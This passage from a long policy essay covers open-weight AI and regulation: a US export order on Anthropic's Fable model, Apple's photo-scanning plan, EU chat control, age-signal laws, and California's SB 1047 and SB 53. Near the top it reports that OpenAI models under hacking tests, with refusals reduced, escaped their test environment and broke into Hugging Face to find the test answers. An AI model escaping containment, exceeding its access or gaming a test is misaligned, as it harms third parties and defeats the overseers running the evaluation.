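Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an emergency, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Nvidia was less cautious. On July 27, three days after many technology companies published their letter supporting open-weight models, it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with 37 founding members. In Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the group cites the breach and asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", though it concedes that people can misuse them. The alliance now lists more than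 100 partners, including Amazon, whose warning had set off the June order. Nvidia also has money at stake, because it sells the chips that people need to run large models themselves.

The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face* notes that neither Z.ai nor OpenAI joined at the start. OpenAI's absence is interesting because its own models caused the breach. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that it had been testing the hacking skills of several models, including an unreleased prototype, with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

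The breach supports the alliance's complaint that safeguards stopped the victim and not the attacker. It also supports the government's fear about Fable, since it shows what models of this kind can do when somebody removes their safeguards. After the breach, OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted access to it. Nobody could have done that if the weights had been public, which is Amodei's main objection to releasing them, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports.

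OpenAI also added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work that it blocks for other customers. If Hugging Face had been in such a programme beforehand, it might not have needed an open model, but it would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company.

### When wide access helps defenders

The security leaders assumed that attackers already had tools about as good as the one the government restricted. An invented example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose defenders need 60 days to find a flaw and another 30 to repair every affected machine, while attackers need 80 days to find it and write an attack. The attackers then have 10 days to use it. Now suppose an AI model cuts the 60 days to 6 and the 80 days to 8 for whoever has it, but doesn't speed up the repairs.

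| Who has the model | Defenders finish on day | Attackers are ready on day | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Everybody | 36 | 8 | 28 |
| Attackers only | 90 | 8 | 82 |
| Defenders, 30 days before attackers | 36 | 38 | 0 |

A ban that worked on everyone would be better than giving everyone the model, because the model speeds up attacks more than it speeds up repairs. A ban that only defenders obeyed would be far worse than either. The security leaders thought only defenders would obey this ban, while officials hoped it would work on nearly everyone.

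The result for wide access is much better if the model also helps with repairs. If it cut the 30 days to five, giving it to everybody would leave only three days of exposure. This is the best reason to take Moussouris's point about fixing and testing seriously, since a safeguard that blocks those tasks removes the help that favours defenders. The example leaves out two things that favour attackers. Wide access adds attackers who could never have found the flaw without the model, and some machines, such as old routers, are never repaired.

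Security companies can cite BloodHound as a good example of a tool that helped defenders after its creators shared it. Testers wrote this free program to find ways through a company's network, and it maps the chains of permissions that an intruder could follow. According to SpecterOps (2026), the company behind it, sharing the program let defenders see the same routes and decide where to block them. SpecterOps sells services based on BloodHound, but its explanation is plausible because a company can correct its own permissions without waiting for a manufacturer. The benefit of sharing is less clear when the flaw is in a product that millions of people own.

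On Fable, the evidence mostly favours the security leaders. Anthropic's tests suggest that anybody could already get the same demonstration from weaker models, including a downloadable one. Anthropic had an interest in that result and chose the outside expert who read the report, but the government published no tests that contradict it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the order rested on an "evaluation of the risks" and that other departments hadn't reviewed it because the law didn't require them to.

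The argument is weaker for Mythos 5, which the same order covered. Stamos himself told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a complete attack without human help. If that is right, attackers could not get the same capability elsewhere. Fable is the same underlying model with more safeguards, so a general bypass would have given the public something close to Mythos. In June officials knew of one narrow bypass, found within days of release, and couldn't know whether a general one would follow. Anthropic had said publicly that such a model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. A temporary shutdown was defensible, and it could be reversed in less than three weeks because the model was closed.

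The form of the order is harder to defend. A rule aimed at military intelligence services didn't need to cover Canadian hospitals or Anthropic's own staff. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, told CyberScoop that export limits on AI models may sometimes be justified, but only under clear rules and consistent standards (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

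The last row of the table resembles Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders the model first. The UK AI Security Institute found that open models match closed ones after four to seven months, which suggests roughly how long such a lead can last. In August, more than 100 organisations signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which describes a limited "defenders' window" before attacks using AI become far more common.

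Early access helps only the defenders on the list. The 2017 Wassenaar exemption covers anybody who is reporting a flaw or responding to an attack, because a court can examine their purpose afterwards. A classifier has to decide at once, based on little more than the request, so AI companies check identity instead. Large firms can pass that check in advance, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, or a small foreign hospital in the middle of an attack, is less likely to have applied. For them, a model they can download may be the only one that works.

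## What happened when the aim was to protect children?

Opponents of a safety rule can often argue that officials have exaggerated the danger, but hardly anyone does so when the danger is the sexual abuse of children. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such cases, received more than 29 million reports in 2021. A coalition against a rule meant to prevent this abuse has to persuade people who want the rule to succeed.

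Coalitions formed, with different results. Apple dropped a plan to search photos on iPhones. The European Union has argued since 2022 about searching private messages. California and Colorado kept new laws on children's ages but exempted most open-source operating systems.

### How Apple planned to search photos on the phone

Most large online services look for child abuse images on their own servers. They calculate a short string of bits, called a fingerprint, from each uploaded picture and compare it with the fingerprints of images that investigators have already confirmed. End-to-end encryption prevents this because only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the server receives scrambled data. Client-side scanning instead makes the comparison on the user's device before encryption.

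Apple announced its version in August 2021. It had made 265 reports to NCMEC the year before, while Facebook had made more than 20 million. The plan covered only American customers, and only the photos their phones were about to upload to iCloud Photos, Apple's storage service.

Apple's NeuralHash program reduced each photo to a 96-bit fingerprint, designed so that a resized or recoloured copy would usually get the same one. Apple included a fingerprint in its list only if child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied it. It scrambled the list with a secret key so that offenders couldn't check their own collections against it, and planned to store the scrambled version on every phone.

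For each photo, the phone would look up the entry at the place in the list where the photo's fingerprint belonged. It would use that entry to lock a small file called a safety voucher, and upload the voucher with the photo. If the photo was on the list, Apple's server could work out the key and open this outer lock. Otherwise Apple would learn nothing from the voucher. The phone would receive no indication of the result in either case.

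A second lock inside the voucher protected the fingerprint and a low-resolution copy of the photo. One key opened this lock on all of a customer's vouchers, but the phone split the key into shares and put one in each voucher. The shares worked like points on a curve. Two points determine a straight line, and more complicated curves need more points. Apple chose a curve that needed about 30, so with fewer matches it couldn't open any of the copies. Once there were enough matches, an employee would look at the matching copies and, if they showed abuse, close the account and report it to NCMEC.

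Apple promised that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year. It had found three false matches in a test on 100 million harmless photos, but assumed a much higher rate of one in a million to set the threshold. At that rate, a customer with 100,000 photos would have a one in ten chance of a single false match, and essentially no chance of the 30 needed to flag the account. This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody causes them on purpose. Within two weeks, programmers had copied NeuralHash out of an iPhone and produced a patch of grey noise with the same fingerprint as a picture of a dog. Apple replied that this wasn't the final version, and that a second check on its servers would catch such tricks.

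### Why Apple gave up

More than 90 civil-liberties and human-rights organisations asked Apple to abandon the plan. Thousands of individuals and the head of WhatsApp, a competing messaging service, did the same. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021.

The fullest technical criticism came a month later in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2021). Ten of its fourteen authors had also written the 1997 paper on the risks of key escrow. *Bugs in Our Pockets* accepted that the scanner left encryption intact, but argued that it defeated the purpose of encryption, because a third party would examine the content before the user could protect it. The paper called this bulk interception spread across everyone's devices.

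Critics of Apple's plan to scan phones had three main objections. First, only Apple's policy limited the scan to known abuse images on their way to iCloud. A government could ask Apple to add other pictures to the list or search everything on the phone, and the owner couldn't check the list because it was scrambled. Second, offenders would have a copy of the scanner, so they could keep altering an image until it no longer matched, or send innocent people pictures made to match. Third, every phone would carry more code for attackers to exploit.

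Apple said it would refuse such government requests. The critics didn't doubt its sincerity, but Apple had already given in to China over VPN apps. The point about evasion is weaker, because Facebook's millions of reports show that many offenders take no precautions. A scanner that careful people can avoid would still catch many others. In July 2022 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical directors in Britain's signals intelligence agency, published a paper arguing that client-side scanning could be safe in many situations if engineers designed each system for a specific harm.

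Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, saying that companies could protect children without combing through personal data. The same day, it announced that customers could choose end-to-end encryption for their iCloud photos, which would prevent Apple from searching them. In 2023 Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, called the decision disappointing and pressed Apple to reconsider scanning for known abuse images. Apple replied, as critics of the plan had argued, that scanning for one kind of content opens the door to bulk surveillance. In December 2024 a woman whose childhood abuse had been photographed sued Apple on behalf of herself and other victims for announcing a remedy and not using it.

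### Chat control

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse online, which its opponents call chat control. It would have let authorities order a message service to search its users' messages for known and new abuse images and for grooming (an adult's approaches to a child for sexual purposes). The orders could also have covered encrypted services, which would have had to scan messages on users' devices (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

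Detecting new abuse images and grooming is technically harder than what Apple planned. Fingerprint matching can only find pictures that somebody has already confirmed as abuse material. To find anything else, software has to classify the content, and it makes many more mistakes.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments, which meet in the Council, must both approve an EU law. In November 2023 the Parliament's civil liberties committee voted 51 to 2 for a version that protected end-to-end encryption and allowed orders only against suspects, with a judge's approval. The governments took two years longer. They needed the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, so a few large countries could block a text. Belgium cancelled a planned vote in June 2024, and Denmark cancelled another in October 2025 after Germany refused to support searches of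 people who were not suspects.

On November 26, 2025, the governments agreed on a version without compulsory scanning. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*, quotes a critic who thought it would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily". Voluntary scanning had been legal since 2021 under a temporary exception to EU privacy law. In March 2026, the Parliament voted by a majority of one against letting software assess unknown private material, according to a post by Patrick Breyer, a former member who campaigns against the regulation. The exception lapsed in April, and in July the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, got it renewed through a procedural manoeuvre. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and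 the social app Yubo scan under the exception.

In the remaining dispute, EU governments want to let companies scan everybody, while Parliament wants to compel them to scan suspects, according to Meister's *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026). Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) reports that the sixth round of talks, on September 29, 2026, produced no agreement on private chats.

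The governments are also divided. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) reports that some oppose orders against named users while others oppose indiscriminate scanning, so the Council's negotiators had no authority to accept the Parliament's model. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a German diplomatic cable from November lists at least nine countries that want voluntary searches for known images, new images and grooming. Some others would allow searches only for known images. France described leaving encrypted messages alone as a concession to the Parliament.

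That concession may not last. In late November the Irish government, which chairs the Council, suggested removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that companies could then scan messages on users' devices (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Nearly 600 scientists signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning before the governments' ambassadors met on December 2 (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). As of December 5, the two sides hadn't reached a deal and were due to meet again on December 8.

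Lawyers, scientists and digital-rights groups kept campaigning after November 2025, when the governments gave up compulsory scanning. They still opposed searches on companies' own servers, which don't restrict anyone's computer. This suggests that the coalition wasn't only defending computers and encryption. Its members seem to share the belief that nobody should search people's messages without suspicion. Konstantin Macher of the group Digitale Gesellschaft said it was "ridiculous" to respond to a choice between the two kinds of scanning by proposing to combine them.

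Child-protection groups disagree with opponents of scanning about how much it harms privacy. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them taken down, says that matching known images works, is already in use and preserves privacy. A coalition of children's-rights groups wants permanent permission for voluntary detection of every kind of abuse, including grooming. The foundation's case is strong for known images but doesn't extend to new images or grooming, where the software has to interpret private photos and conversations. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Green group in the European Parliament, also argues that courts would strike down any text allowing mass surveillance. The stalemate still leaves supporters of scanning with part of what they want, because the temporary exception keeps voluntary searches lawful until April 3, 2028.

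### An age signal in the operating system

California tried a much less intrusive approach. Democratic Assembly member Buffy Wicks introduced the Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, and the advocacy group Children Now sponsored it. The Assembly passed it 76 to 0 in June 2025, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *Age verification signals* (2025).

From January 1, 2027, California will require operating systems to ask for the main user's age when someone sets up an account. The system must then tell apps, on request, whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or an adult. A parent types in the age, and nobody checks an identity document or scans a face. A developer who receives the signal is legally treated as knowing the user's age group, and so can't avoid the state's privacy rules for children by claiming ignorance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's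 *Age verification signals* (2026) presents this as a compromise between a tick-box on every website, which any child can get past, and identity checks, which would send sensitive documents to dozens of companies.

The Act applied to phones, computers and any other "general purpose computing device", and to anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" the operating system. It covered Apple, Google and Microsoft, as well as the volunteers who develop free operating systems such as Linux distributions and FreeBSD.

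EFF (2026) explained to the Assembly why these projects couldn't comply. People usually download such a system without registering, so the project doesn't know who its users are. Many projects have almost no money and no lawyer, and some avoid collecting personal data on principle. Each distribution also combines the work of thousands of people, and the law seemed to make each of them responsible. The penalty is up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, so a project with 1,000 Californian children among its users could in theory owe $2.5 million for one careless mistake. MidnightBSD, a small free system, responded by excluding Californians.

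The largest Linux distributions could partly comply with a requirement to ask users their age. Ubuntu's installer already asks for a name and password, and could add a question about age. But anyone may lawfully change the code and publish a copy without that question, and the original project can't stop them.

### Two ways to write an exemption

Wicks introduced a second bill, AB 1856, in February 2026. According to CyberInsider, she was responding to complaints from Linux developers and EFF. The committee's April analysis instead attributes the bill to Governor Gavin Newsom's request for changes to help streaming services and game companies, whose customers share family accounts across several devices. The analysis doesn't mention open source. The version of the bill under review limited the duty to operating systems with an account setup feature, which was little help to a distribution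 whose installer creates a local account. It also extended the age signal to browsers and websites.

The bill gained its open-source exemption in May, before the Assembly passed it 68 to 1 on May 28. The exemption excludes from the definition of "operating system provider" anyone who distributes an operating system or application on terms that "permit a recipient to copy, redistribute, and modify the software". The Senate then removed the duty on browsers and websites. On July 15 Alajaji (2026) formally withdrew EFF's opposition but repeated that the 2025 law was unconstitutional and dangerous. The final votes were 39 to 0 in the Senate and 69 to 0 in the Assembly, and Newsom signed the bill on September 10. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the final text.

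Colorado's bill, SB 26-051, was more contested. It passed a House committee 7 to 6 and the full House 40 to 23, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Age Attestation on Computing Devices* (2026). The governor signed it on June 3. The signed text, *Concerning Age Attestation for Users of Computing Devices*, also exempts software under open licences, but on stricter terms.

| | California, AB 1856 | Colorado, SB 26-051 |
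|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2027 | July 1, 2028 |
| Operating systems that must ask for an age | Those with an account setup feature | Those whose provider runs or preinstalls a commercial app store |
| Who is exempt under an open licence | Operating system providers | Operating system providers and app developers |
| Extra condition | None | The provider must not restrict the installing of modified versions |
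| Websites that host code | Not expressly excluded | Excluded |

Colorado's extra condition matters because a company can use open-source software in a closed product, as TiVo did with Linux. A phone maker that did the same could claim California's exemption but would fail Colorado's test. California also exempts the distributor, without limiting the exemption to the open-source product. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that Microsoft and Google both distribute some open-source applications and might try to use the exemption for Windows or Android. No court has ruled on this, though a judge would probably be reluctant to read the law in a way that exempted the main companies it was written for. Techdirt's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) asked in June how the law would treat open-source systems inside commercial products,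 and the final text doesn't make this clear.

### What the open-source groups conceded

GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns, conceded the most. In *Why age assurance laws matter for developers*, it agreed that grooming, violent content and bullying are serious harms that "deserve attention". It wanted legislators to define "application" and "app store" narrowly enough to leave out code libraries and the sites that host them, arguing that children face much less risk there than on services that profit from holding their attention. It didn't ask legislators to drop the age signal.

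Four open-source organisations, including the FreeBSD Foundation, made a similar request in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Organizations Weigh in on Age Attestation*, dated May 27. They warned that only large vendors could cope with the rules, and asked lawmakers to learn how volunteer projects work. They didn't object to the same duty for Windows or iPhones. EFF thinks nobody should have to give their age to use the Internet, so it conceded almost nothing about the law itself and only stopped opposing a bill that improved it.

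Children Now and Elevate California supported AB 1856 in April. Elevate California compared age limits online with those for driving, cigarettes and alcohol. Both groups gave their views before the open-source exemption existed, and neither addressed Linux. The unanimous final votes suggest that nobody with influence over legislators fought the exemption.

Legislators conceded less to the film studios, which in 2002 had wanted Congress to require copy protection in every computer but were now objecting to a duty on their own apps. The Motion Picture Association wanted developers to be able to avoid handling age signals by telling app stores to block minors. The committee refused, because any company that disliked the rules could then shut children out. The association also wanted family streaming accounts to rely on their own records of viewers' ages. California only clarified how such records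 override the signal, while Colorado wrote a separate provision for these services.

Similar confusion has arisen in Brazil, where a child-protection law became enforceable in March 2026. Some open-source projects restricted access there before the regulator indicated in draft guidance that free software wouldn't face the same duties as commercial services.

### Matching duties to control

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, draws from the California amendments the general principle that a legal duty should reflect what an actor knows and controls. Apple runs the accounts, app store and software updates on an iPhone, so it can ask for a user's age and pass it on. A volunteer who publishes a Linux distribution has no continuing relationship with the people who download it. Slater stresses that not everything open should be exempt, because a company that sells Linux computers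 with accounts and a store has the same control as any other seller. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, follows similar reasoning. It mostly leaves out free software supplied non-commercially and puts lighter duties on organisations that support open-source projects.

Both American exemptions use the licence as a rough substitute for this standard. The licence determines what the recipient may do, while the standard concerns what the distributor can do. Colorado's exemption is closer, since a provider that can block modified versions has kept some control.

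The exemption worked in America partly because it removed little protection. Most children use phones, tablets and school laptops from a few large companies, so few of them rely on the volunteer systems that were left out. Exempting encrypted messages in Europe would remove more protection, because offenders can install Signal as easily as anyone else. A regulation that excludes it gives up much of what the Commission originally wanted. Apple's position was simpler than either, because no law required the scanner and the company could end the dispute by itself.

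Slater's principle also doesn't settle the argument about encryption. A message service that can't read its users' messages has less control than one that can, but it chose that design. Child-safety groups can reasonably object that a law binding only companies with control will reward companies for giving it up. After December 2022, for example, Apple could no longer check the photos of customers who turned on its new encryption, so a duty based on control would have required nothing of Apple for those accounts. The volunteers behind Linux, by contrast, never had such control.

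## Why was California's SB 1047 vetoed and SB 53 signed a year later?

The EU considered an open-source exemption before California exempted open-source operating systems. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered AI systems in high-risk uses, so it did not cover a model on its own. In 2023 the European Parliament added duties for "foundation models", large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Its draft exempted open-source components from the Act but did not extend the exemption to foundation models.

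EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, which GitHub, Hugging Face and three other organisations also signed, lists duties that a volunteer project couldn't perform. A quality management system needs staff who know the law, and projects that train models on borrowed computers can't log how much energy those computers use. Developers would also have had to keep documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI had worked for almost three years before it became a legal entity. The signers accepted documentation and risk assessment for every foundation model on the market, and wanted heavier duties only for commercial models or those above some threshold. Stability AI's *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models* went further and proposed that sharing a model freely should count as putting it on the market only if this was part of a commercial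 activity.

The Act became law in 2024 with a limited exemption for AI systems released under free licences. The exemption doesn't cover systems that have high-risk or prohibited uses, or kinds of system, such as chatbots, whose providers must inform users. A developer who publishes a model under such a licence, with its weights and a description of its design, needn't write the technical documentation that other developers must supply, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

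The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations (additions, multiplications and the like), and the EU's AI Office can designate smaller models. Meta's largest open-weight model of July 2024, Llama 3.1, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk, whether open or closed, must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from intruders. EleutherAI and its allies had proposed roughly this arrangement, although they hadn't specified a threshold.

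### What SB 1047 required

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which went further than the EU's AI Act. It required a way to shut models down and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that European negotiators never considered either measure.

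As passed by both houses, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if that computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered one with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, if that computing cost more than $10 million. Llama 3.1 was below half the first threshold, so the bill wouldn't have applied to any open-weight model then available.

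Before training a covered model, a developer would have had under SB 1047 to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to test the model and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, and other harms as grave. The developer could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

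Opponents called the shutdown duty a kill switch. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) promised open-source developers that downloaded models would not contain one. But its amended text limited the duty to copies "controlled by a developer" only for derivative models, not for the original models. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in open-source AI companies, pointed this out in August and compared the duty to a backdoor in encryption. The final text fixed the wording, so Meta would have had to be able to turn off a covered model on its own servers, but not on anyone's laptop. The bill therefore placed its main controls on the publisher and would not have required anyone to supervise home computers.

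The bill still held publishers responsible for what others did with the weights. It defined a "covered model derivative" to include unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned without reaching the threshold for a new model. It required the original developer to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. Read literally, the final definition left out copies that cost less than $10 million to fine-tune, which was probably a drafting slip. The omission would have helped publishers little, because they also had to assess what later modifications could do to the model.

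The state's Attorney General could sue if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. A court could also award damages, including punitive damages.

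### Why publishers of weights said they couldn't comply

The main obstacle was fine-tuning, because a very small amount of it can remove a published model's safeguards. The committee's analysts noted that GPT-4 had reportedly learned from 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while OpenAI said that 50 to 100 examples, about 200,000 tokens, were enough to start changing how its models behaved. By those figures, GPT-4's training used 65 million times as much text. Under the bill, the original developer would be responsible for a modified model until somebody had fine-tuned it with nearly a third as much computation as the original training used. The analysts wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible."

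Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that the bill would make developers certify outcomes that were "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify". They compared a model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* concluded that a cautious company's lawyers might see withholding the weights as the only safe way to comply. The article also quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill and thought that any release it stopped should have been stopped.

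The word-processor comparison is weak, because the bill excluded harm to which the model made no material contribution, and information that ordinary people could reasonably find elsewhere. Developers could also have complied, at least with the final version, by trying to fine-tune their own models into something dangerous and publishing them if the attempt failed. An unclear result would have been a problem, because a company can't take back published weights if it has guessed wrong. Mowshowitz's answer depends on how dangerous the models are. In 2024 that danger was mostly speculative, but by mid-2026 open models were only months behind closed ones in hacking, and the rule might well have delayed some releases.

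### Who took sides, and what the August amendments changed

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that companies wouldn't need a licence. Former OpenAI employees wrote in the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) that companies racing to build systems smarter than people might enable cyberattacks or biological weapons. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains large models, also supported the bill.

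The opponents were more varied. Meta objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In June, a group of critics had argued in the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) that the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, warned in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that companies might leave California or not release models there. Google and OpenAI also objected, although the rules on derivatives hardly affected companies that kept their weights private. OpenAI thought the federal government should regulate the most advanced models.

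Wiener had already made concessions. The version the Senate passed in May also covered models that performed similarly to one trained with 10²⁶ operations, so it would have reached cheaper models each year. He replaced that test with the $100 million minimum. In June the committee removed a rule requiring developers to establish that a model was harmless before training it. The California Chamber of Commerce had reasonably called that rule a catch-22.

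The largest changes came in August. Calvin explains them from the sponsors' side in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties. Wiener dropped the threat of perjury charges and a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes, and afterwards wrote to Newsom that it thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but wasn't certain.

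Few others changed their minds. OpenAI announced its opposition after the amendments. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) still warned of serious harm to open source and asked Newsom to pursue alternatives. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) acknowledged that supporters had amended the bill in good faith, but objected to any regulation of model development. Bad drafting therefore explains only part of the opposition. The $10 million floor protected people who modify open models, but the groups that spoke for them also cared whether Meta would keep publishing large ones.

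The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28. The Senate, which had passed it 32 to 1 in May, agreed to the amended version 30 to 9 the next day. Overriding a veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29 (*SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe and that safety protocols must be adopted, but he objected to using a model's size and cost to decide whom to regulate. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions.

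Newsom's veto message doesn't mention open models. If he had meant his main objection literally, he would have wanted a law that also covered smaller models, including most open ones. The campaign for open weights had won changes to the bill, but there is no direct evidence that it caused the veto. It may still have mattered by giving the largest companies respectable allies and showing Newsom that Democrats in Congress sided with them.

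Newsom then commissioned a report from academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The report came out in June 2025 and recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and testing by outside experts.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly required companies to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The comparison below draws on CSIS and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

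| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with yearly revenue over $500 million |
| Before release | Test the model, and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model and its risks |
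| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Shutdown | Required for models the developer controls | Not required |
| Copies that others modify | The original developer must assess and reduce the risk | No separate duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Optional |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
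| Companies renting out computing power | Must identify large customers and be able to shut them down | No duties |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models and hardly needs to, because a publisher can write the plan and the report before uploading the weights, and has to report an incident only after discovering it. The age-signal exemptions rest on a similar principle, that a duty should match what someone knows and controls.

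SB 53 offers considerably less protection than SB 1047 would have, though. Under SB 1047, the state could have punished a developer for releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whereas SB 53 allows the release if the developer describes the risk honestly and follows its own plan. SB 53 relies on companies not wanting to publish a bad plan or be caught breaking the one they published.

The objection in Newsom's veto message also applies to SB 53. The bill kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that he had criticised, and added a revenue test that exempts smaller companies from the heaviest duties. An earlier draft would have required the Attorney General to report to the Legislature if less well-funded developers might pose a catastrophic risk, but legislators removed that requirement. Newsom's stated objection therefore can't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

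Companies responded more favorably to SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it before the final vote. OpenAI didn't campaign against it as it had against SB 1047, but asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state law by following federal or European schemes. Meta, which had the most to lose from rules about derivatives, called the signed law a positive step. Some trade associations, including Chamber of Progress, still objected.

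### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was narrowed in the same way, but within a single bill. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes. CSIS reports that an earlier version covered models trained partly on another model's outputs, a method called distillation, if the computing cost at least $5 million. Legislators were probably thinking of China's DeepSeek, whose cheap open-weight model R1 had alarmed many Americans in January 2025. The final law dropped distillation, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection, and adopted California's thresholds. Incidents must be reported within 72 hours, sooner than under SB 53, and repeated violations carry penalties of up to $3 million.

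Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026, and in June it was awaiting the governor's signature. Its requirements resemble SB 53's, but it would also require large developers to hire independent auditors, which California and New York had considered and dropped. In all three states, coverage depends on the amount of computation and the developer's revenue, whether or not the model's weights are public.

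The audits in Illinois help separate how much a law costs companies from whether a developer that publishes its model's weights can obey it, since both changed together in California. Audits are expensive, but an auditor can examine a company's safety plan just as easily if the company publishes its weights. Being responsible for strangers' modifications is difficult for an open-weight developer whatever its budget.

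### Other explanations for the signature

Federal policy changed between the two decisions. In 2024 Newsom could point to the US AI Safety Institute, which was writing guidance on national security risks. By September 2025 the Trump administration had renamed the institute, dropping "safety", and was trying to discourage state regulation. In July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Newsom's veto message had said that California might need to act alone "especially absent federal action by Congress", so the federal retreat gave him more reason to sign a bill. The retreat explains less well why SB 53 took the form it did. Legislators added a requirement for outside audits in the same month as the Senate vote, then removed it before the bill reached him.

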